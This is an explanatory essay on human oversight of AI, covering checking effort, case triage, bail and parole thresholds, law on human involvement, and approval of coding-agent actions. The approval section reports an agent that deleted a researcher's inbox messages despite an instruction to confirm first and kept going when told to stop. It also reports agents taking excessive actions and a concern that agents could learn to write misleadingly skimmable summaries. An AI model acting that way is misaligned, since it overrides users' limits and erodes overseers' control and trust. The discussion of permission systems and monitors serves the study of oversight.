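*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's paper on the best-known experiment on effort, starts with a model in which a recruiter can either make the effort to find out for certain whether a candidate is good or simply follow the AI. She investigates only when the AI leaves her unsure enough to justify the effort. She makes no mistakes if the AI is useless, because she investigates everyone, or if it is perfect, because she follows it. In between, a more precise AI leaves her unsure less often, so she lets more of its remaining errors through. As the AI improves, their combined accuracy can therefore fall before it rises again.

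Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged whether 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to deserve an interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without AI. Each of the others had an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time or almost always, and the instructions described its accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice, and he scored the other 32.

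Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application without AI, about 30 with the 75 per cent AI and about 19 with the 85 per cent AI. This fits the idea that better AI makes people less attentive. How often they clicked to see more of an application did not differ significantly.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Recruiters with the worse AI were right in 75.4 per cent of cases and those with the better AI in 74.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the worse AI had a clearer advantage on a ten-point score that also took account of their confidence, but that result was only borderline statistically significant.

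Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same numbers. Unchecked, the better AI would have been right 85 per cent of the time, so the recruiters who used it lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. In Collins's view, they relied on the AI too little, and firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. He also notes that the instructions used different wording as well as different numbers for the two systems, so nobody can tell which changed the recruiters' behaviour, and he doubts that the accuracy result would replicate.

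The break-even formula supports Collins on the main point. Recruiters with an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time were right only 74.4 per cent of the time, so they must have overridden at least one in eight of its correct recommendations, however many errors they caught. Those with the almost perfect AI were right only about 85 per cent of the time, even though they knew how good it was. The experiment is decent evidence that people spend less time with a better AI. It does not show that a firm should choose a worse one, because each group's AI alone would have done about as well as the recruiters using it, or better.

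### Paying someone to look

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described why it becomes difficult for an employer to use pay to solve the problem of effort. They called this difficulty the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose the benefits department can't see how carefully the official reads, so it pays her a bonus whenever a result is correct. If she accepts the system's output unread, the result is correct with probability 1 − p. If she checks it and makes no false overrides, the probability rises to 1 − p + pd. Checking raises her chance of a bonus by only pd, so she gains from it only if the bonus exceeds the cost of her effort divided by pd.

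If she values her effort at £3 and catches 60 per cent of errors, the bonus must exceed £50 at an error rate of 10 per cent and £500 at 1 per cent. She would collect it on nearly every claim, because nearly every result is correct. At the 1 per cent rate, the department would pay about £5 million over 10,000 claims to have her correct 60 errors.

False overrides further reduce the value of a check. When the AI's error rate is below the break-even rate, an official who checks is less likely to produce a correct result than one who doesn't. No bonus for correct results, however large, could then persuade her to check, because she would earn more by not checking.

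Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of the result, without false overrides. When pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct result, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate schemes might slow the growth, but any payment that depends only on accuracy still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

According to a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, managers in this position may rationally delay adopting better AI, accept its occasional failures or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The paradox depends on workers caring only about pay and effort, and many officials also want to get a claimant's case right. But professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails, according to the summary.

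Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors, by making the AI give a wrong answer in a small, random share of cases, and pay the worker a bonus for each one she corrects. Her reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants, even if the AI makes few by itself. If the department plants errors in 5 per cent of files, the official's bonus must exceed £100 for each one she corrects. She would collect it on about 3 per cent of files, so the average cost is about £3 a file, which stays the same as the system improves.

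Planting errors would also make them less rare. If the system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, about one file in 17 would contain an error instead of one in 100. But the department would have to make sure that no planted error reached a claimant, and it could plant only the kinds of error that somebody had thought of.

### The fact-checking experiment

When a person doesn't need to see every case, a manager can do better by choosing which cases people see than by paying for constant attention. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) tested which cases to give to people and what to tell them about the AI's view.

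Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, a leading model when the experiment took place in mid-2024. It estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities, adjusting them so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the statements rated at 70 per cent were true.

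In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements after seeing the AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. When the AI put the probability at 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time, while following the AI would have been no better than tossing a coin. When the AI put it below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, people did worse than if they had followed the AI.

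The researchers used this to work out the best policy, in which the AI decides alone outside that range and people decide within it. In the second stage, they tested this policy on new participants against several alternatives. They later estimated how some of the policies would perform using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading mid-2026 model, with internet access.

| Policy | Accuracy with GPT-4o | Estimate with GPT-5.6 Sol |
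|---|---|---|
| People decide every case without AI | 68.9% | Not applicable |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 83.0% |
| AI decides every case | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its help | 74.7% | Not estimated |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its help | 74.9% | 86.7% |

With GPT-4o, giving people every case was no better than leaving everything to the AI, but giving them only the cases the AI was unsure about was better than either. The benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability in the unsure cases made almost no difference, because a probability close to 50 per cent gives them little information.

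People put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40 per cent less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated 50 per cent likely to be true. But Agarwal and colleagues found that this only slightly reduced the quality of people's own information. Participants' overconfidence was the larger problem. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI.

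*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Ozdaglar, 2026) attributes more of the problem to distrust. It estimates from a different dataset that people gave AI information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. It also describes an opposite mistake, in which a person counts evidence twice because she doesn't realise the AI is relying on it too. When this happens, a more capable AI can make her less accurate.

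With GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy would still send 13.9 per cent of the statements to people, down from 45.5 per cent with GPT-4o. But this would raise accuracy by less than half a point over full automation, compared with 2.3 points with GPT-4o. Most of the statements sent to people would be near the edges of the 33–69 per cent range, where people and the AI do about equally well. If people made the final decision on every statement, accuracy would be more than three points lower than if the AI worked alone.

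These predictions have not been tested in a new experiment. They assume that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. The participants were members of the public, and expert fact-checkers might add more. But the estimate may also understate the AI's accuracy. When the researchers examined 20 of the newer model's apparent errors, they found that in 12 the official answer was wrong or ambiguous.

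### Choosing what to check

The same approach would help the benefits department. At an error rate of 1 per cent, its 10,000 claims include 100 errors, and an official who checks them all adds 138 more errors than she corrects. But suppose the system can mark 1,000 claims as doubtful, and these include 80 of the errors. The error rate in that group is 8 per cent, well above break-even. If she checks only those claims, she corrects 48 errors and adds about 18. That leaves about 30 fewer errors than the system would have made alone, for a tenth of the work. About one in twelve of the files she checks would contain an error, which should help her stay alert.

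This works only if the system reports lower confidence where it is more likely to be wrong. If its confidence is the same for everything, the department can't use it to choose what to check. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative similarly advises organisations to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors.

Cases should go to a person when an error would do serious harm, as well as when the answer is uncertain. The pharmacist's hospital might send her every prescription for a drug that is lethal in overdose, even when the system rates the dose as certain. The department could send the official any refusal that would leave a claimant with no income.

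Nobody would then look at the remaining 9,000 claims, which still contain 20 errors that the system made with confidence. If the department reviews a random sample of 500 of these claims, it should expect to find about one error, and the other affected claimants get no help unless they appeal. But a sample can show whether the system has become worse. If a software update raised the error rate in this group to 3 per cent, a sample of the same size would contain about 15 errors.

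Finding no errors in a sample is stronger evidence when the reviewer misses fewer of them. If she never misses an error, finding none in 300 randomly chosen claims gives 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. If she catches only 60 per cent of errors, she needs to check about 500 claims for the same confidence. The department can give her an hour for each sampled claim and have her reach her own decision before she sees the system's, which would also give her regular practice at assessing claims herself.

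## Deciding: settling what the facts leave open

Deciding differs from checking in that there is nothing to compare the output with that settles whether it is right. The benefits department can plant errors in a seizure count and calculate how many the official catches, because the neurologist's letter gives the right number. It can't test her judgement of how many lost working days are too many in this way, because no document gives the right answer.

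The facts can leave a matter open for several reasons. Two values may conflict, such as public safety and a prisoner's liberty. The law may give the official discretion to choose among several lawful outcomes. Or a clear rule may produce a result that the people who wrote it never wanted, so the official has to consider an exception.

### A tax sum, a parole hearing and a hospital bed

If a woman earns £40,000 and owes 20 per cent tax on everything above £12,000, she owes £5,600. If software calculates £6,500, anyone with the figures can prove it wrong. The person who signs off the sum is checking, whatever her job title. But suppose the taxpayer paid late because she was nursing her dying father, and the rules let the tax office cancel the penalty if she had a reasonable excuse. Two conscientious officials could agree on every date and still disagree about the penalty, so someone has to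 decide whether her excuse was reasonable.

Parole boards often have to decide questions that the facts leave open. Suppose a system estimates that a prisoner has a 30 per cent chance of reoffending within two years of release. The board can check whether the system has his convictions right, and whether about 30 in every 100 similar prisoners reoffend in that time. Even if both are correct, the board still has to decide whether a 30 per cent risk is too high to release him.

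The last bed in an intensive care unit leaves the most open. Suppose a system forecasts survival perfectly for two patients:

| Patient | Survival without the bed | Survival with the bed | Further years if she survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, 30 | 60% | 80% | 50 |
| Ruth, 78 | 20% | 50% | 10 |

The bed would raise Ruth's chance of survival by 30 percentage points and Anna's by 20, so a doctor who wants to save as many lives as possible should choose Ruth. A doctor who wants to save as many years of life as possible should choose Anna, because she would gain ten years on average and Ruth would gain three. A hospital that treats people in order of arrival needs neither forecast. No further medical fact would show which of these policies is right.

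### From a prediction to a decision

To turn the prisoner's 30 per cent into a decision, someone has to set a threshold, the level of risk at which the board refuses release. Suppose that only two harms matter: R, the harm when a released prisoner reoffends, and W, the harm of keeping a prisoner who would not have done so. At risk p, release does an expected harm of pR and detention does (1 − p)W. Detention does less harm when p is greater than

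W/(R + W).

Two boards can agree on the facts about this prisoner and still decide differently. A board that considers a new offence four times as bad as a needless stay in prison should set the threshold at 20 per cent, and would keep him in. One that considers them equally bad should set it at 50 per cent, and would let him out.

In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the choice of a threshold for high risk normative, not empirical. They ask whether a 35 per cent risk should count as high, and whether the threshold should be lower for violent crimes than for others. They say a severe judge and a lenient one may differ only in which errors they prefer. The severe judge would rather jail some people who would have stayed out of trouble than release some who would get into it.

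Often someone else has made this choice before the judge sees the case. Dozens of American jurisdictions give bail judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history to score the risk that he will miss court or be arrested again. Imai, Shin and colleagues explain in *Triage Score* (2026) that every jurisdiction calculates these scores in the same way, but each converts them into a recommendation using its own rules, which reflect local circumstances and values. A recommendation of cash bail therefore depends on somebody's view of how much risk to accept, as well as on the defendant's scores.

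That view can influence judges even if they learn nothing new about the defendant. The economist Alex Albright compared bail decisions made with and without algorithmic recommendations and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that judges feel safer being lenient when an algorithm has recommended it, because they are less open to blame if the defendant later offends.

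Even an accurate risk score doesn't measure what an intervention would achieve. Imai and colleagues note that some defendants will be rearrested only if the court releases them without bail, while others will be rearrested whatever it does. Both groups score as high-risk, but imposing bail on the second group takes their money or freedom without preventing the rearrest. A third group will be rearrested only if the court imposes bail. The paper proposes "triage scores", which take account of what would happen under each option. Someone would still have to judge how bad each combination of decision and outcome is, and the paper leaves that to the decision-makers.

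### Who decided, in law

If a clerk signs a refusal because a score was low, a court may have to work out whether the clerk made the decision or only signed an automated one. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can avoid the restriction by showing that a human decided.

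The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) limited that escape in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score when making, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise, the applicant might get no explanation, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the lender might not be able to.

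The Court relied on the German court's description of lending practice. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the German court said that lenders drew so strongly on the scores that a poor one nearly always led to a refusal. The ruling did not establish that SCHUFA had broken the law. As MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains, the German court still had to decide whether the score had played a determining role in this refusal and, if so, whether an exception applied.

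This test concerns the score's influence on the result, not the clerk's position in the process. A clerk who must sign every refusal is in the loop, but Baum and Laux accept that this does not settle the legal question. If she refuses every applicant with a low score, the credit agency may, in law, have made the decision before she saw the file.

In February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D, added by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts, because it came after Brexit, but the reference to profiling invites a similar inquiry.

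Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that have significant effects and use sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contractual need or legal authority. The warehouse worker's disability claim would come under this rule. An organisation may fully automate most other significant decisions if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The law therefore guarantees human involvement in these cases only after the automated decision, and only if the person asks for it. Article 22D lets ministers specify what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

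The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already described such involvement in its AI guidance under the old Article 22. It said that reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it alongside other factors instead of applying it routinely.

Drivers went to court in the Netherlands to challenge Uber's decisions to close their accounts for suspected fraud. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted Uber's explanation that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion, because Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic.

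The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that software suspended drivers when it detected possible fraud and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had failed to tell drivers this. Uber is appealing, and says people are now involved and drivers can challenge a deactivation.

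Hennis proposes that reviewers depart from the system's proposals often enough to prove that they can. This would expose a department whose officials never disagree with the system. But if a system is nearly always right about the facts, a careful reviewer will seldom have a factual reason to overrule it, and a quota of disagreements would encourage her to invent one. A record of what she considered would be better evidence, particularly in cases where the rules left her a choice.

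In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took up the same problem in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. It found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement, and that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view not simply shaped by the system's output. The computer scientist Tom Crick quotes this finding in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) and adds that the reviewer needs permission to act on her view and the practical power to do so in time. The committee called for an AI Bill, but the government made no commitments by its deadline to respond, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

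Someone checking a seizure count should be objective. Objectivity is harder to define in deciding who gets the hospital bed, because two doctors can both be objective and choose different patients. A reviewer of such a choice also needs to know that there is a choice to make. An official who sees only the word "refuse" may not realise that someone set a threshold, or that the claimant missed it by one point.

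### When judges overrule the score

American bail hearings provide unusually good evidence on how people use the power to overrule an algorithm. In trials in Wisconsin and Utah, researchers randomised whether judges saw the PSA. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 Wisconsin cases, and Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 Utah cases. The table shows the share of all cases in which judges departed from the recommendation, including cases in which they hadn't seen it.

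| Trial | Judge harsher than the PSA | Judge more lenient than the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, PSA hidden | 9.4% | 20.7% |
| Wisconsin, PSA shown | 7.4% | 17.1% |
| Utah, PSA hidden | 52.7% | 5.0% |
| Utah, PSA shown | 46.1% | 5.6% |

Seeing the recommendation moved judges about six percentage points closer to it in both states, but most of the disagreement remained. When they disagreed with it, Wisconsin's judges were usually more lenient and Utah's usually harsher, although both states calculated the underlying risk scores in the same way.

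In Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would otherwise have missed court or been arrested, or released someone who would not have. Showing judges the PSA did not significantly change how often they decided correctly. If courts had followed the PSA automatically, they would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it.

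In Utah, whether judges who saw the PSA made better decisions depends on how much weight one gives to each kind of harm. They imposed cash bail less often, so they did better if one considers needless bail very harmful. With other weights, the advantage can disappear or become impossible to determine. The data can't show which weights to use, so people who disagree about how harmful bail is can draw different conclusions from the same cases.

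Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to separate a judge's values from her skill. They studied 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city, where 62 judges saw a locally developed algorithm's recommendations. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

A judge who releases 80 per cent of defendants may do so because she tolerates more risk than the algorithm's designers, or because she misjudges who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants. If the defendants she released missed court or were arrested more often than those the algorithm would have released, her tolerance for risk could not be the reason. Nobody knows how the defendants she jailed would have behaved,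 but the court assigned judges roughly at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the results of more lenient judges.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The 10 per cent who beat the algorithm apparently made good use of information it lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

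This is strong evidence against relying on the typical judge to correct a forecast. But the comparison takes each judge's release rate as given, so it provides no evidence about how many defendants the city should release.

The method also depends on knowing what a good decision is supposed to achieve. The researchers knew this because the city's law allowed bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Sentencing judges, however, may pursue several aims, including retribution and deterrence. If a judge jails a low-risk man for a terrible crime, a study that counts only reoffending will record a needless sentence, even if she understood the risk perfectly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that police and court records leave out crimes that nobody reports. Records of later arrests also don't show the harm detention can cause, such as a defendant losing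 his job while he waits for trial.

### What better predictions leave to decide

The doctor with one bed already has perfect forecasts and still has to choose between Anna and Ruth, so better predictions would not help her. Better predictions would, however, remove part of the parole boards' disagreement. If a system could predict with certainty who would reoffend, every prisoner's risk would be 0 or 100 per cent, and boards with thresholds of 20 and 50 per cent would release the same people. The boards could still disagree about whether a future shoplifting offence justifies another year in prison, or whether the state may hold anyone for something he hasn't done yet.

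A reliable prediction can still be uncertain, however. Even if a score of 30 per cent is accurate, the board still has to choose a threshold. Some of the uncertainty may never go away, because whether a man reoffends can depend on whether he finds work or whom he meets after his release.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that fits this division. Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges in an American bail dataset made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where judges made those mistakes was an improvement, but letting it decide every case was better only on some assumptions about what the policy should achieve.

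The choice of values stays with a person only if nobody delegates that choice too. A parole authority can set a threshold in the software and release everyone who scores below it. Once someone has specified how bad each outcome would be, Imai and colleagues' method can derive a rule for every case. That person then makes one choice for thousands of defendants instead of deciding each case separately. This can be an improvement if they make the choice openly and can revise it, but the official who handles an individual case no longer decides anything.

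Developers can also delegate values without stating them, by training a system on past decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review research by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a model trained to imitate bail judges would have reduced crime more than the judges did, probably because it applied their usual standard more consistently than they could. But such a model also preserves the balance those judges struck between safety and liberty, even if the public or the legislature would now choose a different one.

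### Inconsistent people, consistent machines

The case for keeping people in charge of these choices assumes that they make them with some care, which much of the evidence calls into question. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report extreme differences between asylum judges who receive their cases at random, and signs that judges favour members of their own group and are swayed by irrelevant numbers. Judges say they weigh many factors, but in one experiment on bail, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5 per cent of participants. In Kleinberg and colleagues' data, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent.

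Public pressure affects them too. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Some defendants evidently went to jail because of when their hearings were held, while misconduct hardly changed.

One can defend some of this variation as honest disagreement about how lenient to be, but two defendants with identical records still get different results because they were assigned different judges. If a jurisdiction wants one standard of leniency, it has good reason to set a common threshold instead of letting each judge apply her own.

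But taking discretion away from judges just moves the value choice to whoever sets the threshold, and the system will apply a bad threshold to everybody. No rule can anticipate every case that should be an exception, either. The skilled 10 per cent of judges show that people can sometimes add something useful, but a court can't reserve discretion for them, because the researchers' estimates were generally too imprecise to identify them individually.

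A better arrangement is to separate the general standard from the exceptions. The benefits department could publish how many working days a claimant must normally have lost to qualify for payment, so that claimants and politicians can argue about it. The official would then decide only whether something about this claimant makes the standard a bad fit, and write down her reason. If she made exceptions for forklift drivers but never for cleaners in the same position, a colleague who read a year of her reasons could ask her why.

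## Approving: giving permission before something happens

Suppose the benefits department requires the official's manager to authorise the letter refusing the warehouse worker's claim. The manager didn't assess the claim and may know less about epilepsy than the official does. His signature matters because the department requires it before the letter can be sent.

Approving is an act of authority. The action is unauthorised without the approver's permission, even if he did not make the plan and is no better at making such plans. Approving differs from checking because the approver may refuse a proposal that contains no mistake. The manager might hold back a correct refusal, for example, because a court is about to rule on the regulation behind it. Approving also differs from deciding because someone else has set the options, and the manager can only say yes or no to the letter in front of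 him. If he starts to weigh how many lost working days are too many, he has taken over the official's decision.

### A knee, an invoice and 200 files

A patient who signs a consent form for a knee operation probably couldn't find a fault in the surgeon's plan, but she doesn't need surgical skill to give or refuse permission. She may refuse an operation that every surgeon would recommend, and her refusal doesn't imply that the surgeon was wrong. If she is choosing between surgery and physiotherapy, she is also deciding, but signing the form only gives permission for this operation. She needs to know what she is agreeing to, so the surgeon has to explain the risks first.

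Suppose a company lets its buyers spend up to £5,000 and requires the finance director's approval above that. The director can turn down a correct invoice for £6,000 because cash is short this month. By setting the limit, the company has approved every smaller purchase in advance without seeing it. A buyer who splits the £6,000 into two payments of £3,000 follows the wording of the limit but defeats its purpose.

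In the third case, a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for a user, asks to delete 200 files it has identified as unused. The agent may well be better than the user at working out which files the program needs, but she can refuse because she wants to keep her old drafts. More often she will refuse because she suspects a mistake, so here approving and checking usually happen together. She can't authorise the deletion of a colleague's files, even if the computer accepts her approval.

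A rule requiring permission relies on obedience unless a separate control blocks unapproved actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Nothing outside the agent prevented the deletions. By contrast, a payment system that requires the director's code before releasing money blocks an unapproved payment even if the buyer ignores the rule.

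### What the approver sees

People can give an agent permission in several ways, which differ in what the person knows at the time and what they can still stop.

| Form of approval | What the approver sees | What she can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | The next command or file change | That action, but nothing already done |
| A whole plan | The intended steps, before work starts | The plan, but not later departures from it |
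| A class of actions, in advance | A description, with no actual case | Anything outside the class |
| A time window for a veto | The proposed action, if she looks in time | The action, until the window closes |

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative to approving each action in Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. The default at the time was for the agent to ask before every command and every file change. The user may learn little from each request, even though approving every action looks like the tightest control. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that the prompts show commands but not their effects on the user's files. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

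A plan gives the user a better idea of what the agent is trying to do, but the agent may not follow it. Research reviewed by Mitchell and colleagues found that experienced developers nonetheless treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. A user who wants more control can ask the agent to stop for confirmation at set points. In an experiment cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants preferred these intermediate confirmations to a single one at the end.

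Permission for a class of actions can be narrow or broad. Users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session (OpenAI, 2026). Administrators set limits that users can't override, such as websites the agent may never contact. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where agents help scientists run computing workflows. An agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but it must ask before it writes anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change there could alter the agent's own permissions. It must always ask before it submits a workflow.

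With a veto window, the action goes ahead if the person does nothing, so this is not approval in the strict sense. A review deadline can look similar, but the action still needs someone's permission if an unanswered request passes to a colleague or lapses. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends pausing high-risk actions for a person to review within a set time, with a procedure for when the usual reviewer is unavailable.

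### How often people say yes

Mitchell and colleagues call it approval fatigue when people who must repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. This fatigue is hard for users to resist because they want the job finished, and every refusal delays the work.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, and a careful user would have approved those too, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

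Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in human approval looking bad. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Even so, the refusal rate was low from the start, so fatigue can explain only part of the problem. Many testers may not have recognised the danger, or may never have read such requests closely.

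Users also turn off permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative.

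An earlier Anthropic study suggests that some of this is a change in how users supervise the agent, not just neglect. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder, and experienced users did so more often. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when needed, which works only for actions slow enough to interrupt.

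People can approve bad work even when they make a real effort. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the supplied tests, but the researchers had warned participants that those tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

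In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but it often had nothing to do with the defect. Some reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. The experiment tested whether people accept finished code, so it doesn't measure fatigue from permission requests. But it does suggest that a final request for approval, however rare, won't help much if the approver doesn't know what to look for.

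In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". He said people asked to approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false alarms, eventually miss a real emergency. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* summarises the interview.

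A record full of approvals can mislead whoever uses it next. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only show that the user is tired. Mitchell and colleagues have a worse fear, that if developers train an agent on what users approve, it may learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. They argue that this could happen and do not measure it, but the incentive is real wherever approval counts as success.

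### From single actions to limits

Approving each action becomes harder to defend as agents become more reliable and take on longer tasks. If an agent errs on one step in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, used a version of this calculation to argue that companies can't simply leave agents alone. But a person who approved every step would have to review 1,000 requests, of which, on average, only one would be wrong.

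Suppose each approval request from an AI agent takes ten seconds of a developer's time, worth 10p. She would want to refuse one request in 1,000, but she notices only one in ten of those. She therefore stops one unwanted action per 10,000 requests, at a cost of £1,000. Asking her is worthwhile only if an unwanted action does more than £1,000 of harm on average. If the agent improves so that unwanted actions are a tenth as common, and she is no more attentive, the threshold rises to £10,000. As the agent improves, requests to edit a draft will stop being worth her time long before requests to delete a customer database.

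An approver who sets a limit in advance spends time on it once, however many actions it covers. She can also write it when she is fresh and has colleagues to consult. AWS now sells a service called Greenlight for enforcing such limits. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the service uses automated reasoning to block actions that violate a company's policies. It can enforce a rule but can't ensure that the rule is a good one.

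The company keeps its authority under this arrangement because it still decides what the agent may do, but it loses the chance to refuse a permitted action for a reason nobody foresaw. For example, a rule that lets the agent delete temporary files also lets it delete one where a colleague keeps her only notes.

People may also be poor at setting limits. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another relied on an automated reviewer. The third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

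The standing rules gave the weakest protection. The share of excessive actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approval of each action and 14.5 points lower than with the automated reviewer. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the excessive actions still came back to them as requests. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The session was short, with at most 18 requests, so the study did not test how well approval of each action works over a long working day.

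Experienced users can make the opposite mistake and approve too much in advance. Anthropic found that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions for commands. Many of these permissions let the agent run any Python program, which in practice lets it do almost anything.

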